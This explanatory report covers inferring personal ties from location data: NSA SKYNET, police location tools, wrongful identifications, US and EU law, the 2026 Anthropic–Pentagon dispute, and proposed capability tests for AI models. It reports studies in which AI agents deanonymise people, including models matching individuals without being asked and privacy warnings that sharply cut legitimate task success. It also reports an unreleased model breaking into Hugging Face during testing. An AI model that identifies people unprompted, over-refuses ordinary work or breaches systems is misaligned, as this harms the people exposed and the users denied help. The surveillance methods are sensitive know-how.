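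To test the method, the researchers left out one courier and trained a random forest on the other six and on ordinary Pakistani phones. They then compared the omitted courier's score with those of 100,000 random phones. They repeated this for each courier and set the threshold so that the software would miss half of them. At that threshold, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. After the researchers added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008%.

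The NSA doesn't give the number of couriers in Pakistan, so the last two columns of this table assume one.

| Version | False-alarm rate | Innocent phones flagged among 55 million | Precision with 1,000 couriers | Precision with 100 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| With added examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 10% | 1% |

The better version has a likelihood ratio of 6,250, compared with 2.35 for the Los Angeles friendship method, but most of the people it flags would still be innocent because couriers are so rare. With 1,000 couriers among 55 million phones, only about 1 phone in 55,000 belongs to a courier.

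The rates are uncertain. Missing half of seven couriers means missing three or four, and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The 0.008% corresponds to about eight of the 100,000 random phones. The added examples were phones whose travel patterns the analysts had found "interesting", so the software may have learned the analysts' idea of a courier as well as how couriers behave.

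According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, the statistician Patrick Ball called SKYNET's method "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how the NSA trained it. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated the 99,000 false alarms and reported that the system had apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His phone's movements probably resembled a courier's because he often travelled to conflict areas for work.

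The claim about deaths goes well beyond the evidence. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that the slides are old and that nobody outside the agency knows whether the NSA later refined the method, dropped it or used it. The slides don't connect a high score to a drone strike. Analysts would not necessarily have pursued everyone above the threshold, since the researchers also ranked the phones and examined the top of the list. Six of the 100 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance, far more than the 0.13 expected by chance, but this only measures agreement with earlier suspicions. The other 94 may have belonged to unidentified couriers, or to journalists or lorry drivers.

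SKYNET used co-location in some of its other analytics. The NSA's second *SKYNET* presentation lists co-travellers and common contacts among them, along with travel patterns and frequent changes of handset.

### Tools that police can buy

Police forces can buy location searches instead of building their own tools. Fog Data Science, a US company, has sold them Fog Reveal, a program that searches advertising data. In its marketing, the company promised billions of location records from more than 250 million devices. An officer draws a boundary on a map, chooses a period and gets the advertising IDs of the phones that apps recorded there. The officer can then see where else a chosen phone went, often including where it is kept overnight. To look for associates, the officer can check which other IDs appear in several of the same places. Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* reports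 that US federal agencies buy advertising data for much the same purpose.

Searches for vehicles that travel together are a more explicit form of co-location inference. Examples include Flock's Convoy Search and Associate Analysis, which Vigilant Solutions, now part of Motorola Solutions, has sold. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Hamadanchy described the US Border Patrol's own network of number-plate readers, built secretly across the country, whose operators look for movements they consider suspicious. Little is known about their criteria.

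These companies advertise coverage and speed, but it is hard to find figures on how often the vehicles or phones their searches link belong to people who know each other. A rough calculation shows why such figures matter. Suppose 300 drivers pass a camera every weekday, each at a random moment in the half hour around a suspect's usual time, and the search counts two cars as together if they pass within a minute of each other. Over 20 working days, each driver has about a 15% chance of being counted with the suspect at least three times, so a search with that threshold would link the suspect to more than 40 strangers. Using several cameras along the same commuter road would help less than one might hope, because cars that pass the first camera together will often pass the next one together too.

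### People whom location data wrongly implicated

The best-documented mistakes involve linking a person to a place rather than to another person. In December 2018, police in Avondale, Arizona, arrested Jorge Molina for a murder, partly because Google's data put a phone signed in to his account near the shooting. They held him for almost a week. Molina had sometimes signed in to his account on other people's phones, and the police later suspected another man, who had sometimes driven Molina's car.

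In January 2020, Google told Zachary McCoy of Gainesville, Florida, that the police wanted his account data. His exercise app had recorded him cycling past a burglary victim's house three times within an hour on the day of the crime. The location data was correct but had nothing to do with the burglary. The police dropped their request after his lawyer challenged it.

The two cases show how a co-location search could fail before it scores any pairs, though neither man was wrongly linked to an associate. If someone else carries a phone signed in to Molina's account, software will attribute that person's companions to Molina. McCoy's rides would have put him near everyone who lived on his route.

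Wrong links between two people are probably harder to notice. Molina had an alibi and McCoy had a record of his ride, but a person can't easily show that they don't know someone. Many people would never learn that software had linked them to a suspect.

### Police and contact-tracing data

Contact-tracing apps collected more direct evidence of who had been with whom. Singapore's government had said it would use TraceTogether's data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could use the data too, and in February Parliament passed a law limiting police use to investigations of serious crimes, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. By then the police had sought the data once, in a murder investigation.

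The German app Luca held less information. Guests scanned a code when they entered a restaurant or bar, so the records showed who had been in the same venue, but not who had sat with whom. In late 2021 a man died after a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz. Police looking for witnesses obtained the details of 21 guests through the local health office, although German law allowed the use of such data only for fighting the epidemic. The prosecutors later apologized. As scientists who opposed central databases had feared, a legal ban didn't stop an authority that could reach the data. In Singapore, the law itself turned out to be looser than the public had believed.

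### US law on obtaining and buying location data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police need a warrant for most criminal searches, and a judge may grant one only if there is probable cause. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government carries out a search when it obtains a phone company's records of which towers a phone has used.

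The U.S. Supreme Court extended this to data from apps in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a credit union robbery in Midlothian, Virginia, police got a *geofence warrant*, which ordered Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Google first supplied the data without names, the officers narrowed the list in two steps, and Google then identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. The police had told the magistrate that the data could also point to possible accomplices, which would mean inferring a relationship from co-location at one place within one hour.

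On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled that obtaining the data was a search, even though the data covered only a short time. It rejected the argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google store his locations. Google's records were more detailed than the phone company's records in *Carpenter*. They located a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes, or 720 times a day, while the phone company's located one 101 times a day. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Three of the nine justices dissented.

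The ruling has less practical effect than it might have had a few years earlier. Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020, but since July 2025 it has stored location records on users' own devices and can no longer answer these warrants. Police can still ask phone companies for a list of every device that used a given tower, or buy location data.

Whether the government needs a warrant to buy location data is still open. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* notes that both Supreme Court cases concerned data that the government had compelled a company to hand over. US agencies have assumed that buying data is different. The press report *Intelligence Analysts Use US Smartphone Location Data Without Warrants, Memo Says* says the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it didn't read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercial data. Its analysts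 had searched such data for Americans' movements in five investigations over two and a half years. Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, cite a letter from Wyden that also names the FBI, the tax authority and the border agency as buyers of phone locations or browsing data.

The argument for the agencies is that brokers sell voluntarily, and that the government should be able to buy what an advertiser can. *Chatrie* strengthened the argument against them. If people don't give up their privacy by using ordinary apps, it is hard to see why they should lose it when the app's maker sells the data. Lower courts still have to decide what counts as truly sharing data and what kind of consent that takes, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026). Canaan (2022), in *A Fourth Amendment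 Loophole*, looks at remedies for users of the prayer app Muslim Pro, who are unlikely to have expected the government to be interested in their locations. Congress could settle the matter itself. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill from Wyden and three other lawmakers, would require a warrant for data from brokers, according to The New Republic.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a location record is still personal data if it carries an advertising ID in place of a name, and anyone who buys it needs a legal ground for using it. Under a separate directive, police may process personal data only if a law provides for it and their task requires it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that police may obtain revealing phone location records only to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security, and only after a court or an independent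 body has approved the request. Buying data is therefore not the obvious way around the rules that it is in the United States. But national security is largely outside EU law, and the rules didn't stop brokers from offering reporters the German and Belgian data described earlier.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Purchased data became an issue in a large public dispute in 2026 between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, over what the military could do with Anthropic's model Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.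 These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. His example, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), was purchased data. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, he wrote, and AI can combine these scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

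The department argued that the government decides how to use its tools, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance and only wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). There is a serious case for this view because elected officials, unlike companies, answer to voters. Government task forces have also warned for decades that US intelligence would fall behind if it ignored commercial and other open data about adversaries.

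The disagreement between the two sides was narrower than these statements suggest. According to press accounts that Bang and Gallagher summarize, Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but not on unclassified bulk commercial data about Americans. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown* reports that the Pentagon was ready, late in the talks, to drop phrases that would have weakened its commitments, such as "as appropriate", but the two sides still disagreed about the bulk data. Both could say they opposed mass surveillance because they meant different things by it. If buying location data without a warrant is legal, then analysing it for the whole country is probably a "lawful use", whether or not one calls it surveillance.

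The public argument was much more about privacy and control than about accuracy, although Anthropic told the department that Claude wasn't safe for mass surveillance and might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Neither side published a figure for how often an AI system would be right about people's associations. Because only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of people in a country are associated, most of the associations a system inferred could easily be false. A false association in an intelligence file can do harm even if nobody misuses the system.

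The department gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to accept its terms. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the same day Secretary of War Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the designations rested on two different laws. The cases have gone opposite ways:

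- **California, 27 August.** The district court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once the military was using it.
- **Washington, D.C., 25 September.** A federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility.

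Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, not whether it may use AI to analyse location data it has bought about Americans, although the ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, filed a brief in the appeals court about the dangers of such analysis. The outcome of the cases still affects this practice, because a company that refuses to allow it now risks losing far more than one contract. In March, Wyden asked Anthropic and three competitors whether they forbid government customers from using their products to analyse commercial location and browsing data.

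On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

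## What general AI systems add

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic argued that AI can assemble scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In co-location inference, general AI systems most change the steps that used to take a skilled person hours: putting a name to a phone, working out what a place means to someone, and combining records from several sources. They change comparing traces and scoring pairs less, because software has done both with little effort for years.

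| Step | Who did it before | What a general AI system adds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding co-locations | Ordinary software | Nothing new, though an agent can write the software |
| Scoring pairs | Formulas or specially trained models | Nothing new, but it saves a programmer's time |
| Naming a phone's owner | An analyst, over hours | The same for a few dollars, in minutes |
| Interpreting places and routines | An analyst or a specially trained model | A quick guess that needs no training data and is often wrong |
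| Combining sources | An analyst who goes from one database to the next | The best models can do much of it |
| Deciding whether a tie is real | An analyst | No measured improvement |

### Scoring pairs

A coding agent can easily write the few lines of code needed to compute location entropy. Having a language model judge every pair of people would be impractical. A city of a million people has about 500 billion pairs, so even at a tenth of a cent each the job would cost $500 million. The agent is useful for choosing a method, writing the program and examining the resulting short list.

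The closest test of this uses film ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeats a well-known 2008 attack in which Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix users to named people by the films they had rated. The agents received the rating histories of 1,000 anonymous users, plus a few ratings by one of them with the scores and dates slightly altered, and had to find that user. They had plain-language instructions and could write and run code.

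With eight known ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right user 99% of the time, and the original hand-built algorithm did about as well. With only two ratings, GPT-5 was right 79% of the time and the algorithm 56–60%, depending on its settings. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time, with large differences between runs. So an agent can reproduce a specialist's method without the specialist's help, and sometimes do better when data are scarce. But the test always had exactly one right answer among the 1,000 users, whereas in a search for relationships, most pairs of people have none.

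### Why traces and contacts identify people

A pair score connects two device numbers, not two people, but de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points, each a place and time, are usually enough to single out the trace behind a number. Each point rules out most of the remaining phones. Suppose the points were independent and 1 phone in 200 was in the right area at any given time. One point would leave 7,500 of the 1.5 million phones in their data, two would leave about 38, and three would leave only the right one.

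A person's location points aren't fully independent, since a neighbour who was nearby on Monday night was probably there on Tuesday night too. But a workplace, a gym and a weekend trip soon distinguish the neighbours from each other. Thees and colleagues cite a later study of country-scale data in which four points were still enough to single out up to 93% of people, so being part of a larger population gives very little protection.

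Someone can single out a location trace in a dataset without knowing whose it is. A colleague who remembers four places where you were last month could find your trace, but a stranger has to start from the trace and look for a name, and the best clues are usually the home and the workplace.

A person's contacts can identify them even when the data contain no locations. Someone who phones the same few people on a similar schedule each week is recognizable even after the phone company replaces every number with a new code. In 2022, Creţu and colleagues trained software to recognize people by such patterns. Among more than 40,000 phone users, it identified 52% from their contacts and their contacts' contacts. In Bluetooth records of who was near whom, direct contacts alone identified people more than a quarter of the time. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues,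 2026) describes earlier work that matched users across social networks by their connections alone.

Co-location analysis produces a network of inferred contacts. Replacing the device numbers in that network with random codes does not make it anonymous.

### Naming 18 of 43 people

The most direct evidence that AI agents can name the owners of location traces comes from Thees and colleagues, who tested this on 43 Swiss volunteers. The researchers didn't choose volunteers for how visible they were online. About half lived in single-household buildings and the rest in shared ones.

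To make the simulated traces realistic, the researchers modelled them on data from a real broker and added position errors, gaps and invented leisure stops. The agents worked out the likely home and workplace, searched public sources for people connected with both, and looked for independent confirmation of the best candidate. They stopped whenever the evidence was too weak. They didn't contact anyone or use fake profiles.

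The researchers also searched by hand to establish who could be named from public sources at all.

| What public sources allowed | People | Agents gave one name | Agents gave a household | Agents gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person | 25 | 18, all correct | 2, both correct | 5 |
| Naming only the household | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 16 | 1, wrong | 1, wrong | 14 |

The agents named 42% of all participants and 72% of those who could be named. About 95% of the 19 names they gave were right, though with so few names the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 99%. They gave up on five people who could be named, and for two of these they had found the right name but judged the evidence insufficient.

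With nobody watching, the agents worked on four people at a time and finished all 43 within a day.

In 2007 John Krumm tried something similar with two weeks of real GPS traces from 172 drivers. His software estimated where each driver lived, converted that location to an address and looked the address up in a free telephone directory. It named about 5% of the drivers. The mapping software often returned the wrong address, and the directory had no entry for 43% of the addresses that drivers reported.

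AI agents probably don't account for all of the rise from 5% to 42%. Maps have improved since 2007, and far more people now have a public profile with their name and employer. In the Swiss sample, 32 of the 43 people had a LinkedIn profile and 33 appeared on a company website. Krumm used real traces, while the simulated ones all came from one program that placed people neatly around a home and a workplace. Thees and colleagues didn't compare their agents with a human analyst or with conventional software using today's maps, so the agents' share of the gain is unknown.

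The agents ran once per person, so the study doesn't show how much results vary between runs. The agents also depended on Swiss public registers, which have no exact equivalent in some countries. Real data could be harder to work with because the positions are noisier, or easier because the leisure stops are real and may match a club's published membership list.

The study covered one person at a time and didn't test for ties between people. By a rough calculation, using the agents to search for associates would turn a list of device numbers into over 100 names, nearly all of them irrelevant. In an earlier example, software reported 258 associates of a suspect, of whom 8 were real. Trying to name all 258, at an average of $2.24 each, would cost about $580. At the Swiss rates, the agents would name about 108 correctly and 6 wrongly, and only about 3 of the people named would be real associates.

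Names can also help remove false associations, because they make it possible to search public sources, which are a different kind of evidence from location data. Suppose a web search found a sign of a personal tie, such as a wedding photo or a jointly owned company, for half of the real associates and for 1 in 200 of the others. Among the people correctly named, the search would leave an average of 1.7 real associates and 0.5 strangers, so about three quarters of the remaining names would be right, up from 3%. I made up these two rates, and they could easily be much worse in practice. A shared employer, for instance, would be weak evidence of a personal tie, since everyone in the suspect's office building might have the same one.

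### Writing, search histories and photos

Lermen and colleagues tested whether agents could identify people from their writing. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave agents a summary of each user's posts. The agents named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These people were probably easier to identify than most, because anyone who links to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying hard to stay anonymous.

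In a second test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts:

1. A language model summarized each account.
2. Software turned the summaries into lists of numbers and picked the 100 most similar accounts for each profile.
3. Language models chose the best match, or none, and rated their confidence in it.

At a threshold where 99% of its answers were right, this method found 45% of the people. Without the third step, it found 4%. A version of the 2008 Netflix algorithm, adapted to professional details such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

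Every person in that test had a matching account. The researchers used anonymous Reddit accounts to estimate what would happen if matches were rare, as they usually are in a search for ties. They calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method would find at least 9% of the matches, with 90% of its answers correct.

The data can't establish that the method would reach 90% precision when matches are so rare. To do that, it would have to give a wrong answer for fewer than about one person in a million, and the researchers tested it on only 5,000 people without a match. Even if it made no mistakes on them, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,700, which would put precision under 2%. The result does show that a few people are so distinctive that a model can match them with great confidence.

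Ko and colleagues also tested the search histories that AOL released in 2006 without users' names. From 1.6 million histories, they picked the 40 most promising, which had many distinctive details. An agent with web access named 10 people whom the researchers could confirm. Because of this selection, the result is weak evidence about the average user.

Photos can reveal a place even if the phone's location records don't. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photos in California, many of them selfies or pictures of homes, and asked 13 AI models where each was taken. They compared the models' answers with those of 268 non-experts.

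| | Share of photos placed within 564 m | Median error when it gave an answer | Share of photos answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 6.0% | 37 km | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 17.4% | 4.4 km | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.7% | 4.6 km | 85% |

California law treats a location as precise if it is accurate to within 564 metres. That is too coarse for finding meetings, because two photos that seem to come from the same place could have been taken more than a kilometre apart. Photos are more useful for filling gaps in a trace, for example by showing that someone was in San Diego on a weekend when their phone recorded nothing. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

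### Interpreting places and routines

Language models encode general knowledge about places, such as what a maternity ward is and that people rarely visit a courthouse for leisure. Several teams have used this knowledge to interpret location traces. *Deciphering Human Mobility* (2024) describes a method that infers a person's occupation and sequence of activities from phone locations and writes a description of them. *HiCoTraj* (2025) does the same for demographic traits. Neither needs training data on people whose occupations or traits are already known, which is an advantage because such data are scarce and sensitive.

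In *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how residents of US neighbourhoods move about, for example whether they travel far from home. The models saw census figures and information about the buildings, and answered low, neutral or high. The best model was right 43.5% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional models trained on real mobility data. Guessing among three equally common answers would be right 33% of the time.

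Abrar and colleagues found that the language models relied on coarse assumptions, some about protected groups, that often stayed the same from city to city even where the data differed. They also cite a study in which models reproduced stereotypes about race and gender when predicting which places people visit, and a benchmark, MobQA, on which models looked up facts in GPS traces well but had trouble reasoning about long traces. Location entropy does not consider who the visitors are, but a language model interpreting the same visits could judge a tie more likely because of the kind of neighbourhood where two people met.

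Gao and Wu (2026), in *LLMs for Human Mobility*, sort research on language models and movement into five tasks: planning trips, generating traces, simulating populations, predicting movements and interpreting them. The list does not include inferring who knows whom.

### Combining records from different sources

*Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, November 2026) comes closest to testing the whole chain. It simulates the daily lives of about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and the records they would leave with phone companies, banks, number-plate cameras and public offices. Because the researchers know what happened in the simulation, they can check every answer.

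In one benchmark, an AI model gets a question and some initial evidence, then queries 15 sources. The sources share no common identifier, so the model has to look up a number plate from the camera records in the vehicle register, or trace a phone number from a call to the subscriber's account. Wrong identifications lose points. The benchmark has 32 kinds of task, some involving staged crimes or callers who give false accounts.

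Most of the 16 models failed and named people without support from the records. A few of the strongest solved most of the tasks and declined to answer when the evidence was insufficient. Even these were sometimes misled by common deceptions, and Semenov and Dorofeev conclude that none could replace an investigator.

The two kinds of task that involve ties are identifying who lives with a given person and finding a named relative. A model may be able to solve both from surnames, addresses and phone contracts, so success wouldn't show that it can infer relationships from movements.

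The simulation gives each tie two separate numbers, one for how often the two people are together and one for how close their relationship is, so its records include strangers who are often together and friends who rarely are.

No published test seems to have given a general AI system only co-location records and scored the relationships it inferred. Claims about whether such systems can do this well are therefore extrapolations from the related tasks above.

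### New ability or lower price

The claim that finding hidden relationships is an "emergent" ability of general AI systems could mean either that the systems can do something nobody could do before, or that they make known methods cheap and available to people without special training.

The best evidence for a new ability is GPT-5's result with two film ratings and the Hacker News search, where the older method found almost nobody. But both tests compared the AI with an algorithm, and the photo study compared it with people who had no expertise. None of these studies compared it with a skilled investigator who had enough time. Lermen and colleagues believe that an investigator would recognize the same clues and that models mainly reduce the cost. Thees and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models inferred personal details from short texts about 240 times faster than people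 and at a hundredth of the cost.

*TraXion*, a specialized model, learned general patterns from people's visits before it learned to identify friends. The general stage did not make it better at identifying them. When its developers skipped that stage and trained the model directly on known friendships, its average precision was slightly higher, at 0.917 instead of 0.901. Because *TraXion* isn't a language model, this is only weak evidence about general AI systems.

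For co-location, the second reading fits the evidence better. The formulas for scoring pairs are public, so an agent that applies them isn't discovering anything. The first reading would gain support if a general system, given only raw traces, ranked real ties better than the published methods.

A lower price can still expose many more people to investigation. Investigating someone through location data used to take hours of skilled work, which partly protected people because only important targets were worth the effort. At $2.24 per attempt, a jealous ex-partner who can get the data can afford an analysis that used to require an intelligence agency or a newspaper's data team. An agency that could once examine 100 people can now examine 100,000, but it will have to deal with correspondingly more false associations.

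General AI systems may also identify people without being asked to. In another test, Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without, in which exactly one person appeared twice. In one version, the shared details were times and places, such as when someone started work or entered a restricted area. When asked for an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 still matched the person in 14 of 20 cases and GPT-5 did so in 5. When asked to find the match, Claude 4.5 succeeded in 17 cases and GPT-5 in 18.

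This is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers designed the ordinary analyses to need both tables, and comparing the tables makes a match easy to notice. Each table also had only ten rows and no near-duplicates, whereas real data includes people a system would confuse, such as two colleagues who start work at the same time and use the same doors.

Instructions can prevent some of this, but they can also make the model worse at legitimate work. Adding a privacy warning reduced how often Claude 4.5 matched people whom the user had named, from 98% of cases to 3%, but it also reduced the model's success at the legitimate part of the task from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's success rate fell much less, from 87% to 82%. Refusals would be harder to apply to co-location, since the code that counts how often two phones share a cell is the same whether an epidemiologist or a stalker runs it.

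### Explanations that make coincidences convincing

An analyst may well distrust a pair score on its own, but a language model can also supply an explanation for it. If two phones are often at the same gym and the same café on Thursday evenings, the model can write that the pattern is consistent with a close friendship or a discreet affair. This adds no evidence, although it sounds as if it does, because it only describes the same co-locations, which would look identical if both people went to the same exercise class.

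Lermen and colleagues give an invented example of how this can happen. Two film reviews both praise an actor, a rooftop scene and its neon lighting, and the model matches them because these are "three specific details unlikely to co-occur by chance". But anyone who liked the rooftop scene would probably also mention the actor and the lighting, so the three details are closer to one piece of evidence. Counting GPS, Wi-Fi and number-plate records of two neighbours as three independent signs of a tie is the same mistake.

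Language models also give plausible reasons for wrong answers about movement. In an example from *Towards Efficient and Evidence-grounded Mobility Prediction with LLM-Driven Agent* (2026), a method predicting where someone would go next treated the person as a factory worker, assumed they would stay in the area of their latest movements, and ranked the wrong place first. The actual destination was lower on its list.

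However, reasoning helps on average. In the Hacker News test, letting a model examine the candidates raised the share of people found from 4% to 45% at the same precision. A model might similarly improve a list of possible ties by taking into account that a bus station is busier than a hospital ward.

None of these studies tested whether analysts trust a false association more when it comes with a fluent explanation. Some probably would, particularly if the explanation confirms what they already suspect. It is useful to ask how many other pairs in the city would fit the same explanation. For two people who take the same bus every morning, there could be thousands.

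## How to test general AI systems for this capability

AI developers already test new models for dangerous abilities before release, so they could also test how well a model infers who knows whom. Their current rules don't require this.

### What developers test now

Four documents largely determine which abilities developers test. Three are developers' own rules: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The fourth, the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act.

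| Framework | Version | Dangers on its list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and AI with unintended aims |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI with unintended aims; automated research |
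| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |

None of the lists includes surveillance or inference about people. Neither does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with EU and Californian law.

The main reason is probably that the companies set a very high bar for severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its "Usage Policy and societal impacts research". Inferred ties mostly harm people one at a time, as when software links someone to a crime suspect. But they could also cause mass harm, for example if a government used them to find every member of a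 banned movement.

The EU code comes closer to covering surveillance. Signatories commit to looking for risks beyond the four in the table, and the examples they draw on include "privacy and the protection of personal data". The code also lists "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as a possible source of risk. A developer could conclude either that it should test for surveillance or that surveillance isn't a systemic risk.

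The civil liberties group CDT objected to this kind of discretion while the code was still a draft. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticizes the drafters for moving privacy and discrimination to an optional list, and blames a narrow reading of the AI Act that requires a direct causal link between a risk and the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act gives this reading some support, because it defines a systemic risk as one specific to those abilities. If ordinary software infers ties just as well, the risk isn't specific to advanced AI. Whether the code covers this ability therefore depends partly on how advanced models compare with ordinary software, and nobody seems to have published that comparison.

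Some developers test how their models respond to requests for help with surveillance. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's report on the model, describes an updated "tracking and surveillance suite" of multi-turn conversations. Sonnet 5 did about as well as its predecessor and tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier. These tests measure how a model handles requests, so a model could do very well on them and still be excellent at finding people's associates.

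According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework because its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability and another unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework. Both reasons for the rewrite concern hacking, so the new version may well leave out surveillance again.

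### Two systems in one town

Suppose a town has 10,000 people with 10 ties each. They form 49,995,000 pairs, of which 50,000 are tied. Two AI systems search the town's location records.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.001% |
| Real ties reported | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| False associations | about 499,000 | about 500 |
| All reports | about 529,000 | about 5,500 |
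| Precision | 5.7% | 91% |
| MCC | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 79.5% | 55% |

On a balanced test, A scores far higher than B, which does barely better than chance. In the town, about 17 of every 18 pairs on A's list are false associations, while nine out of ten pairs on B's list are real. A developer that investigated only models scoring above 75% on a balanced test would investigate A and ignore B, although B exposes people more reliably.

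A can still be harmful, because its list can be the first stage of a longer search. If an agent then searched the web for signs of a personal tie, with the same invented success rates as in the earlier example of 258 reported associates, about 15,000 real ties and 2,500 false associations would remain. Precision would be 86%, with three times as many real ties as B reports. A test should therefore score the whole chain from raw records to final list, as well as the individual steps.

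### Building the test

**Base rate.** The share of tied pairs in the test should match the share in the population where the system would be used. Checking all 50 million pairs would be impractical, but testers can estimate precision by asking people about a random sample of the reported pairs, and recall by asking a random sample of residents to list their ties. For B, a sample of 400 reported pairs would give precision to within about three percentage points, and 200 residents listing 10 ties each would give recall to within one or two points.

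The test also needs hard negatives, which are untied pairs that are difficult to tell from friends, such as colleagues, neighbours and people who commute on the same train. Suppose each person in the town belongs to 50 such pairs, making 250,000 in total, and B wrongly reports 1% of them. That adds 2,500 false associations and reduces B's precision from 91% to about 63%. A random sample of pairs would contain very few hard negatives, so testers should collect them deliberately and publish the error rate for each kind.

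**New people, periods and cities.** The fraternity study showed how much a score can fall when the software has to predict a later period. A test should also use people and cities that are absent from anything the system learned from. This is harder with general AI systems, because developers train them on much of the public internet, which includes check-in datasets with the users' friend lists. An agent with web access could also download the answers. Testers therefore need data that they collected after the model's training ended and have never put online. They can also add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets developers recognize a test file and remove it from their training data.

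To test whether a system can detect concealed ties, testers could pay 100 pairs of volunteers to meet ten times in a month and warn them that software will try to link them. Some would leave their phones at home, some would meet only in crowds and others would choose their own methods. As a control, another 100 pairs who never speak to each other could go to the same gym at the same hours. If the system found 30% of the 100 hidden pairs, that estimate of its recall would be accurate to within about nine percentage points.

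Unlike real accomplices or lovers, these volunteers share no history, home or friends, so a system that relies on such clues has less to find. The test should also include real couples who agree to hide their relationship for a month.

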